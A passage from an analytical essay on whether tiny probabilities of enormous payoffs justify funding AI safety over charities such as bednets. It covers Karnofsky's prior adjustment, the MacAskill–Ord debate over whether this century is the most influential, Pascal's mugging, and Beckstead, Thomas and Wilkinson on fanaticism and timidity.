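If the error grows with the claim, larger claims again count for less, although the adjusted value only falls back toward the prior mean of 14. So under a log-normal prior, whether a larger claim should count for more also depends on whether the people who make such claims are wrong by more orders of magnitude. They probably are to some extent, because a claim of a billion is usually the product of more guesses than a claim of 1,000. But it is a much stronger assumption that the error keeps pace with the claim indefinitely.

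### Power laws and Karnofsky's test

Karnofsky thought that even most power-law priors would lead to the same broad conclusions. Multiplying X by the probability of reaching X tests whether that probability falls faster than X rises. If the product eventually shrinks toward zero, extreme outcomes contribute less and less to the expected value. If it grows, ever larger and less likely outcomes dominate, and the expected value is infinite before anyone looks at any evidence.

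The table gives this product for four priors. The last two are Pareto distributions, a common kind of power law. When the smallest possible value is 1, the probability of a value of at least X is X^−α, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

| X | Normal | Log-normal | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | less than 10^−22 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 10 |
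| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Only the last prior fails the test. Karnofsky expected any prior that failed the test to have strange and problematic implications, of which Pascal's mugging is the best known.

Kaas argued that passing the test isn't enough to defeat existential risk charities. Suppose the number of lives a project saves per million dollars follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 10. If good international aid saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, one project in 1,000 is that good. If existential risk work saves at least 100,000, only one in 1,000,000 is. The more extreme outcome is 100 times larger but 1,000 times less likely, so it contributes a tenth as much to the expected value. Evidence that favors the more extreme outcome by more than ten to one would reverse the order.

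Even if only one project in a million has an extreme impact, a donor can quickly discard most of the others because they aren't trying to have one. The donor also doesn't have to find the single best project. A list of 100 candidates, one of which saves 100,000 lives per million dollars, already averages 1,000 lives per million dollars, the same as good aid. Kaas also noted that people often become confident of things that were very unlikely beforehand. If you run into a friend in a foreign country, the prior odds against it being that person may be billions to one, but you are soon almost certain of it.

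The example of the friend is less encouraging than it looks, because people have a lifetime of practice at recognizing faces and quickly learn when they are wrong. Evaluators who pick out the best aid charity in 1,000 have trial results and cost data. A donor comparing AI safety projects has little of either, so getting to ten to one is harder than it sounds, though still far easier than overcoming 10^22 to 1.

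A Pareto prior also changes how the adjustment works. Let s be the standard deviation of the error, measured in natural logarithms. For a claim far above the minimum, Bayes' rule gives:

adjusted value ≈ claim × e^(−(α − 0.5) × s²)

With α = 1.5 and an error of one order of magnitude (s = 2.3), the formula divides every such claim by about 200. A claim of 100 million becomes 500,000, and a claim of 10 billion becomes 50 million. The second claim is still 100 times as large as the first.

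### Reasons for a low prior

If the prior decides the result, a skeptic needs evidence for a low one. Karnofsky appealed to experience, arguing that many actions could have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation but few turned out that way. Kaas suggested that this reference class might include religious claims about the end times, schemes for permanent social change, and attempts to intervene at decisive moments in the nuclear arms race. But a handful of failures is weak evidence against a claim that a project had only a small chance of success. If each of ten projects had a 10% chance of visible success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time.

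Kaas also doubted that anyone's personal experience could support an extreme prior. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere might expect the first swan they see in the southern hemisphere to be white, but they shouldn't put the chance of another color at one in a million. Similarly, a long record of ordinary charities provides little evidence about a new kind of project.

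Another reason for skepticism is that if such bargains existed, someone would already have taken them. Kaas answered that AI risk is easy to neglect because it cuts across many academic fields, sounds absurd to many people, and has no smaller version that would prompt governments to prepare, the way small asteroids prompt them to prepare for large ones. But Kaas conceded that the same facts are evidence that the problem isn't real.

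### How likely the estimate has to be

Kaas also used a cruder model that avoids choosing a curve. In it, an estimate is either exactly right or worthless, so its expected value is the claimed value multiplied by the probability that it is right. In a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, Anna Salamon had estimated that research on AI risk saved eight expected lives per dollar, counting only people then alive. That is about 10 cents a life, against $1,000 for international aid. Aid therefore saves more expected lives per dollar only if Salamon's estimate has no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

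The figure of eight lives per dollar is out of date. It comes from a time when very few people worked on AI safety, and it included a 30% chance that current work would be the reason humanity managed to make AI safe. Kaas thought that cutting the figure by a few orders of magnitude might not affect the argument. But Greaves and MacAskill's conservative inputs imply a cost of about $12,000 for each life saved among people now alive, roughly 100,000 times the cost implied by the earlier figure. Bednets, at $4,000 a life, would then save more lives per dollar than AI safety work, even if the $12,000 estimate were certain to be right.

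The threshold of 1 in 10,000 therefore doesn't apply to more recent estimates. With a baseline risk of 5% instead of 0.1%, the cost in the running example is $240 a life, and the estimate must be at least 6% likely to be right for the donation to match bednets. With the original baseline risk but 10^14 future people also counted, the cost is $1 a life and the threshold drops to 1 in 4,000. A donor who counts future people therefore needs very little confidence in the estimate. One who counts only people now alive needs moderate confidence, so ordinary doubts about the inputs are enough to change the answer, even without an extreme prior.

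### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied to Kaas's post that he agreed with its title, and had never meant the adjustment to rule out existential risk charities. He had meant it to defeat the case for a charity that gives no strong argument that it can make a difference, and relies on the thought that even a tiny chance of success would be worth the money. He believed that many readers found this reasoning sufficient. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", objected that hardly anyone on LessWrong did. By 2013 Karnofsky and Kaas agreed that a charity needs a strong case for its likely impact, and disagreed mainly about how strong it must be.

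Karnofsky also denied that the prior gave an extremely low probability to any particular event. He applied it to how good one action is compared with others, not to how many lives an action saves. Suppose action A seems to have a one in ten billion chance of saving 10^30 lives, and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. A's estimated value is vastly greater than B's. That estimate could overstate the gap because A is less likely to work than it seems, but also because B does more good than anyone has counted.

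Beckstead likewise argued that saving a life or reducing poverty also affects economic growth, politics and technology, and through them the far future. If humanity has a good chance of a long future, these ripple effects could be very large, and work aimed directly at existential risk need not be many orders of magnitude better than ordinary charity. A prior that includes these effects avoids the mistake of using a prior that ignores future people to judge an estimate that counts them. It also blocks the charity doomsday argument, because humanity can have a great future without any one charity being immensely better than the rest.

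Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect, the speed at which humanity settles space. If a country of 100 million people brings settlement forward by a month in total, each person accounts for about a billionth of a year. On one model of space settlement, a year's delay loses about as much as a one in several billion chance of extinction. Aid that saves one life for $1,000 would then do as much for the far future as cutting the risk of extinction by one part in billions of billions. A $1 billion project to reduce existential risk would match that aid per dollar if it had a one in several trillion chance of success.

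That calculation covers only speed. Growth could also make civilization safer by making it more stable, or more dangerous by bringing forward dangerous technologies. Either effect could be much larger than the gain from speed, and nobody knows which is larger. Kaas thought it would be a surprising coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make the future safer. Beckstead also suspected that global health wasn't the best choice, but saw a wide range of options between stopping a particular asteroid and promoting growth in general. Ripple effects therefore seem a good reason to expect a smaller gap between AI safety and other work, but not to conclude that there is no gap.

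### How Karnofsky's view of AI changed

Karnofsky later became one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), which Karnofsky wrote while helping to run the foundation, explains why. From 2007 Karnofsky had found MIRI's concerns interesting but felt unqualified to judge them. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed them, which Karnofsky took as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 Karnofsky guessed that the main counterargument was that advanced AI could be built as a "tool" that gives people information rather than an "agent" that acts on its own.

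That interpretation of the experts' silence turned out to be wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI and came to think that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the question and had no particular rebuttal. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made arguments much like MIRI's. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it received a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no researchers use the distinction between tools and agents against the book. A conference in early 2015 confirmed that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) also made agents look easier to build than tools, and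 their workings harder to inspect.

Karnofsky made these updates because of evidence about AI and about experts, and none of them required him to stop adjusting rough estimates toward a prior. In the 2016 document, he still calls it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaws, and he still holds that donating to GiveWell's top charities can be rational for someone who cares about future generations. He had also learned that leading people at MIRI generally argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the most important scenarios, which put them outside the main target of the 2011 argument.

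Karnofsky had believed that people rarely achieve much without trying something, seeing the results and changing course, but became more hopeful about projects without that kind of feedback after reading about the history of science and philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's document also says that Karnofsky would be quicker to investigate strange but important-sounding ideas, and slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against them. In the terms used here, Karnofsky kept the adjustment but adopted a less skeptical prior for this kind of idea.

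Karnofsky's view has since shifted further. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he had joined Anthropic and put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity remained reckless. Someone who holds that view doesn't need to argue from tiny probabilities of catastrophe.

### The prior against living at a special time

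Another skeptical prior uses centuries as its reference class instead of charities. If AI could soon determine humanity's whole future, people alive now have more influence than almost anyone else who has ever lived or will live. MacAskill argued that this would be an extraordinary coincidence. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he measured a period's influence by how much a person concerned with the long-run future could achieve by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it.

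MacAskill supposed that civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is one in a million. Assuming that the most influential century falls in the first tenth of history raises the prior to 1 in 100,000. Raising it further to 10% would require evidence that is more than 10,000 times as likely if this is the most influential century as if it isn't. For a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, that ratio is about three.

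The evidence for this century's importance consists mostly of informal arguments, and people in earlier periods could have made similar ones. Early Christians, the leaders of the Reformation and those who fought in the world wars might all have thought they were living at the decisive moment. If such evidence would certainly appear in the most influential century, but in only one ordinary century out of 100, it multiplies the odds that this century is the most influential by 100. A prior of 1 in 100,000 then rises to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, but he called the range made-up and unstable.

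Ord replied in a comment that the prior was doing most of the work and was the wrong one. Extinction, or an event that fixes humanity's values permanently, can happen only once. If it happens early, it can't happen later, so the prior should favor early times. Suppose the chance of such an event in any century is an unknown number p, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is the average of p, weighted by how well each p predicts the record so far:

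∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance for this century at about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred a variant that gives more weight to values of p, the probability per century, near 0 and 1, which makes the chance about 1 in 4,000. He also preferred to count people rather than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the two rules then give about 5% and 2.5% respectively.

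The table combines each prior with MacAskill's illustrative factor of 100. Ord didn't use that factor and said only that the available evidence could easily push the probability above 10%.

| Prior | Before the evidence | After evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MacAskill, all expected centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| MacAskill, first tenth of history | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
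| Ord, by centuries | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Ord, by people | 2.5% to 5% | 72% to 84% |

MacAskill had several objections to Ord's prior. It concerns whether a decisive event will happen, while MacAskill's concerns whether this is the most influential time, and a decisive event that nobody can affect wouldn't make its time the most influential. Laplace's rule also gives silly answers when applied to other superlatives. The first person would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person in history, despite expecting billions of successors. If there will be only three people, their chances of being the most influential sum to three quarters, when they should sum to one because one of them must be. The answer also depends on whether the count begins with the first humans, the first cities or the first computers.

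Ord conceded that Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without a decisive event, which counts against the prior he had used. He also accepted that this long record without one might reduce or remove the effect if people started out unsure which prior to use. But he maintained that a uniform prior supports too strong a conclusion, that extinction in the next century is almost impossible, and that it does so partly by assuming how long humanity will last.

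That seems right to me as a criticism of using either prior to settle the matter.

 Ord's weaker claim, that early times deserve more weight than a uniform prior gives them, is much easier to accept than any exact figure.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky reached a figure between the two. A century chosen at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important if humanity's future is about as long as its past, and less than a 1 in ten million chance if civilization lasts for billions of years. But Karnofsky thought it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilization to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give that a 10% chance of happening within the next 100. Either assumption gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most to that civilization's launch. Karnofsky put the probability for this century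 at 15% to 30%, so by Karnofsky's reckoning the evidence still had to raise the prior by a factor of about 100.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, continued to defend the skeptical view, concluding that the claim is "quite unlikely to be true". The published version doesn't give figures for the prior or the posterior, and *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* expressed regret about this. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, argued that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and criticized both of the main arguments against the claim.

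MacAskill's practical question was whether to spend money now or invest it. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 grows to about $17,000 in 200 years, so someone who expects equally good opportunities later has a strong reason to wait. But MacAskill thought that even a 0.1% chance that this century is the most influential might justify spending significant resources on the work that would be best in that case, such as AI safety.

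This prior also doesn't affect some estimates of AI risk. In a later correction, MacAskill explained that the prior is one in n if civilization lasts for n centuries, and that it counts against the combined claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead. A person can expect a high risk of extinction this century without believing in an enormous future. The estimate of $12,000 a life counts only people alive today, so it doesn't require this century to be more influential than any other.

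## Pascal's mugging and what the charge means for AI risk

Pascal's mugging started as a puzzle about probability, not as an objection to AI safety work. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Almost anyone would refuse to pay, but multiplying even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest by that many lives gives an expected value that seems to favor paying.

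Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value. Pascal still refuses, because a promise of 20,000 livres is much harder to believe than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion of them:

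10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 expected days

Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

In Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God that gave the puzzle its name, the reward is infinite, so any probability above zero gives an infinite expected value. But a god who rewards only atheists would offer an infinite reward too, so it is easy to argue that the possibilities cancel out. The mugger's offer is finite, so objections to infinite values don't apply to it. Opposite possibilities don't cancel exactly either. Paying the mugger might get the people killed, but the mugger said the reverse, and that is at least slight evidence that paying would save them. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability is enough to give paying the higher expected value.

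### Why the payoff outruns the probability

Karnofsky answered the mugger by arguing that the error in a claim grows with its size, so a larger claim counts for less. Yudkowsky worried about a different prior, one that favors simple hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data, the prior probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million.

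That is not strict enough, because a short program can describe a huge number. Suppose the story about magic powers and simulated worlds takes 1,000 bits to spell out. Its prior is then about one in 10^301. If the mugger claims 10^310 lives instead of 10^18, the story takes only a few more bits, but the expected value becomes enormous.

The table shows how complicated the whole story must be for the prior to reduce the claim to one expected life.

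| Lives claimed | Bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 60 |
| 10^80, about the number of atoms in the observable universe | 266 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 332 |
| 10 to the power of a googol (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10^100 |

For the first three rows, the story may well be complicated enough. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave a random person less than a one in 10^18 chance of having such powers, and thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the problem. But a story about a googolplex lives can't plausibly need more bits than there are atoms in the universe, since a few words can define the number.

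The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that an agent of this kind is in trouble even if nobody makes it an offer. The agent knows how its environment responded to some past actions and is considering a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function f that fits the record, and it gives each of them a positive probability p(f), no lower than some floor that a computer could calculate. Its utility function U is computable and unbounded, so there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. The expected utility of the new action is a sum over the hypotheses:

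EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for k. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, including one divided by the probability floor. Each time B exceeds this bound, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits the record and has a utility of size at least B(n). That size is at least one divided by the hypothesis's probability, so the hypothesis's term in the sum has a size of at least 1. There are infinitely many such terms, so the sum does not converge.

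For such an agent, no untried action has an expected utility, so it can't use expected utility to compare paying the mugger with refusing or with buying bednets. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to whole policies for an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly. De Blanc suggested that the agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or that its utility could depend on something other than its own perceptions. He thought the simplest remedy might be a bounded utility function, which limits how much any outcome can be worth.

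This is a serious problem for expected value as a general theory of choice, but it gives no reason to prefer bednets to AI safety. The estimates in the running example avoid it only because someone chose to include a few outcomes of fixed size and leave out the larger possibilities, which keeps the sum finite.

### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed reducing the prior for any claim that one person can affect a great many others. If one person decides the fate of N people, hardly any of those N people can be in that position, so your prior chance of being that person should be roughly one in N. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* expresses this as a one in 10^n chance that someone has the power to affect 10^n people. The expected payoff is then about one life, whatever number the mugger names. Pascal reasoned similarly when he doubted the promise of 20,000 livres more than the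 promise of 100.

Yudkowsky objects that someone with this prior could never change their mind. Suppose the mugger claims to be able to save a googolplex lives, you refuse, and the mugger tears open the sky to prove it. Starting from one in a googolplex, you would need evidence about a googolplex times as likely if the mugger is honest as if not to believe the claim. By Yudkowsky's generous estimate, a century of sight and hearing can't supply a ratio above 10^(10^26), which is far smaller. The penalty would also force you to reject simple equations that fitted every observation of dark energy if they implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

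Calculating the expected value partly solves this problem. If the torn sky is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and the expected value rises from one life to a billion. You should then pay, and the decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of N. This is sensible, but you would be paying while still virtually certain that the mugger was lying. Yudkowsky disliked that, and said that in such a case he would conclude that his prior had been wrong.

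The penalty also has to be combined with the prior for simplicity. Otherwise every possible N contributes about one expected life, and the total is infinite. In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of no better proposal, but regarded the problem as wide open. A later defence, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, says the most promising way to justify refusing is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that this would still allow some long-shot gambles.

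Yudkowsky also applied the penalty to humanity's own future. If around 10^80 centuries of life could follow, and about 100 billion people have lived so far, the prior chance of being among the few who come early enough to affect all of it is around one in 10^68. Believing you are one of them despite that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he argued that looking around the room gives you far more. This argument assumes the vast future. Looking around can't show that the future will be large, because people whose species is about to die out would see the same room. But the argument does show that a penalty of this kind need not make it impossible to believe that we can influence the future.

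### Whether it helps to expect mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell tested a more modest defense by continuing Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people who maximize expected value. The muggers always ask how likely the victim thinks they are to deliver on a promise, then offer enough happy life to outweigh the low probability. Arnauld suggests planning ahead for mistakes in estimating such tiny probabilities.

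In the dialogue's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, given the evidence, and the other half have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell the two groups apart, so the chance averages about 5 × 10^−17 whichever group he assigns a mugger to. Suppose each mugger offers a reward that would be worth 1.5 days if Pascal's guess were right. If he guesses 10^−16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. That offer is really worth about 0.75 days, less than the wallet, so Pascal should refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is really worth more than 7,500 days, so he should accept. He therefore refuses the muggers who seem more honest and pays the ones who seem less honest. The offer in Bostrom's story, which looked worth 100 days, is still worth about 50.

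Arnauld then tries a more realistic model, in which Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. Guessing too high adds more to the average than guessing too low takes away, so the errors don't cancel out. The true probabilities center on 10^−16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the errors have a standard deviation of three. Russell has Arnauld conclude that Pascal should cut an estimate of 10^−12 by a factor of 225, enough to refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. However, the formula used earlier for log-normal priors gives a mean of about 10^−11.6, because the long upper tail more than offsets the fall in the median to about 10^−14.8. That mean is slightly above the original estimate, so Pascal should accept the hundredfold return too.

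Whichever figure is right, the correction is finite, so a mugger who can promise any reward can promise one large enough to overcome it. Expecting your own errors therefore isn't enough to make you refuse.

A large but finite correction may be enough when nobody is setting the payoff to exploit you. Arnauld contrasts the muggers with future donors who must choose between nets that prevent fevers and a speculative project to build magical machines. Those donors are only trying to estimate how much good they can do, so such a correction could change their choice. The same applies to most estimates of AI risk. But someone who answers every doubt about the probability by raising the number of future people from 10^14 to 10^24 is doing what the mugger does.

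### How the charge reached AI risk

People were soon comparing any argument with a large payoff to Pascal's wager. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) complained that this kept happening to cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He argued that the wager fails because its probability is tiny and equally tiny probabilities offer the opposite payoff for the same action, not because the payoff is large. In a later comment he repeated the sentence "PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS". By 2013 he regretted having coined "Pascal's mugging", because people were using it for any charitable proposal with high stakes, whatever its probability.

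He was right that high stakes don't imply a low probability. An asteroid on course for Earth would put everyone's life at stake, and astronomers might be nearly certain that it would hit. But larger claims can still be less likely on average, and the penalty Yudkowsky accepted in the same 2013 post assumes that they are.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made the charge against AI safety in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (August 2015). Matthews had been to a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and several people there had called global poverty a "rounding error". According to the excerpts in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), people at the conference commonly responded to Matthews's doubts by arguing that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk outweighs global poverty,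 because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews replied that the same logic would require giving $10 to a wizard who promised to save humanity with a spell.

Matthews also objected that the probabilities were made up. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might reduce the risk by 10^−17, which would save an astronomical number of expected lives, or by something like 10^−66, which would save almost none. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell which figure was closer to the truth.

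In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Scott Alexander (2015) answered that nobody should ever use a probability like 10^−66. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The next presidential election then ends in an exact tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the researcher is found to have won the lottery twice in a row. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gives about 10^−65, so giving the donation a 10^−66 chance of working means treating its success as ten times less likely than all of them happening together. Alexander added that the AI risk movement generally agreed that Pascal's mugging arguments were shaky, and didn't depend on them.

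This rules out 10^−66, but it doesn't show what the right number is. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a $1,000 donation needs only a 2.5 × 10^−53 chance of preventing extinction to do as much good as the same amount spent on bednets at $4,000 per life saved. Almost any probability a person would seriously propose is higher, which is why the argument looks like a mugging. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the required chance is about 3 × 10^−11, and a 10^−17 chance is too small by a factor of three million.

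In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Ryan Carey (2015) argued that Matthews had confused uncertainty with extreme skepticism. Matthews had questioned whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would let a computer dominate people. Carey thought these doubts should move a guess closer to 50%, not to 10^−15. This is reasonable for some of the inputs to the baseline risk, but Matthews's numbers were for how much a $1,000 donation would reduce the risk, and being unsure whether AI is dangerous doesn't bring that reduction anywhere near 50%. Carey's comparison with politics is more relevant. It comes from Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who estimated that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. People may think volunteering is a poor use of time, but Wiblin had never heard anyone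 reject it merely for combining a low probability with a high payoff.

### What critics mean by the charge

Some critics who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging mean that the probability is tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests that Pascal's mugging isn't a worry when the probability is at least one in a million, because people routinely and sensibly act on risks that small. Pilots train for engine failures that happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and astronomers track large asteroids although the risk per century is no higher than that. In the running example, the probability that the $1 billion makes a difference is comfortably above one in a million, but the probability for a $10,000 share of it is far below. The post therefore allows any reasonable way of grouping small contributions.

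To settle this version of the charge, one has to estimate the baseline risk and how much of it the work removes, and decide whether to judge one donation, one organization or the whole field. Price's reply covers only the baseline risk. People were still arguing in 2026 about how likely any one actor is to avert the catastrophe.

Other critics use the charge to mean that the probability has no evidence behind it, whatever its size. A commenter named Richard drew this distinction under the same post. Richard would accept the calculation if good astronomical data showed that a tracking program had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, but would call a probability Pascalian if someone had more or less made it up and it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On this view, even a 10% risk of AI catastrophe could be open to the charge, and pointing out that 10% is large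 does not answer it. Relevant evidence would include forecasters' track records, base rates from similar technologies, and experiments on whether safety methods work and keep working as AI systems become more capable.

The post's author agreed that the weakness of the evidence matters, but preferred to lower the estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then act on the result. That seems better than setting unsupported probabilities aside, because someone who decides to spend nothing on AI safety is also relying on a guess about the risk.

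The charge can also mean that anyone could exploit the reasoning by naming a large enough number. Yudkowsky wondered in 2007 whether he was refusing to pay because of an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make", and Matthews makes the same complaint with his wizard example. The argument can also work without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions affect it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that once you take one-in-a-sextillion chances seriously, you have to consider every other outcome that unlikely. For example, delaying a stranger on the way home might change which child they conceive, and that child might transform the world.

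One can test for this by lowering the probability and seeing whether the recommendation ever changes, which doesn't require a forecast of AI risk. With a 5% baseline risk and only people alive today counted, the running example gives a cost of $240 a life. If the risk is 1,000 times lower, the cost rises to $240,000 a life and bednets are the better choice. An argument that still favors AI safety however far the probability is lowered, because 10^52 people might live in the future, would work just as well for the wizard.

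## Decision rules that give tiny probabilities little or no weight

Someone who wants to refuse long shots, however large the prize, needs a rule other than maximizing expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story about a bargain with the devil to show that every such rule has a consequence that is hard to accept.

In one thought experiment, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After n trades, you hold a ticket for 10^n years that works with probability 0.999^n. That probability is about one half after 693 trades and about 2 in a billion after 20,000. In the story, you die that night after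 making 50,000 trades, which left your ticket with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

Each trade looks like a bargain, but the whole series looks like a disaster. There are only three ways out:

- You can accept the final gamble. This is fanaticism, the view that some tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.
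- You can refuse one of the trades. At that point no prize, however large, would make up for a chance 0.1% lower. They call this timidity.
- You can give up transitivity, the principle that if one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third.

If you give up transitivity, you can prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. But then you would pay the devil for the first ticket back, and he could start the trades again. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined toward this solution and say little about it.

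Timidity has strange implications even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of winning a prize that saves 1,000 lives, and a timid theory ranks it at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Changing the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives, but only 999 in the 1% of cases where it malfunctions, is clearly an improvement. So is a further change to 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and saves nobody if the prize malfunctions. The timid theory implies that this raffle is no better than the original, even though every change was an improvement.

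### The case for accepting the gamble

The main example in Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. Bednets would certainly save one life. Research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Wilkinson concludes that the research is better however small that chance is, provided it isn't zero.

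Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions are reliable. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% chance is negligible, but they are weaker evidence against ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^100, which nobody has shown to be a mistake.

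Wilkinson's more important argument is a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose you think a one in a billion chance of saving any number of lives is no better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If you think that chance could still be better than saving one life for certain, given a large enough prize, then your ranking changes when every number of lives is multiplied by 1,000, although the structure of the choice is the same. If you think no prize would be large enough, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Bounded utility leads to the first problem, and ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to the second.

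Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. In a working paper, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) construct a gamble that a fanatic must rank above every one of its possible results. Given any first prize, a fanatic must prefer a 1/2 chance of some larger second prize. The fanatic must also prefer a 1/4 chance of a still larger third prize to getting the second for certain, and so on. The gamble combines these chances, with a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and so on without end. Whichever prize it pays out, the fanatic preferred the gamble's chance of the next one to getting this one for certain, and so is bound to be disappointed.

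A fanatic also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible and must choose between building a utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value. Fanatical descendants would spend nearly everything on the search, and would continue even as it kept failing. They would value AI safety mainly as a way to raise the chance of an infinite payoff.

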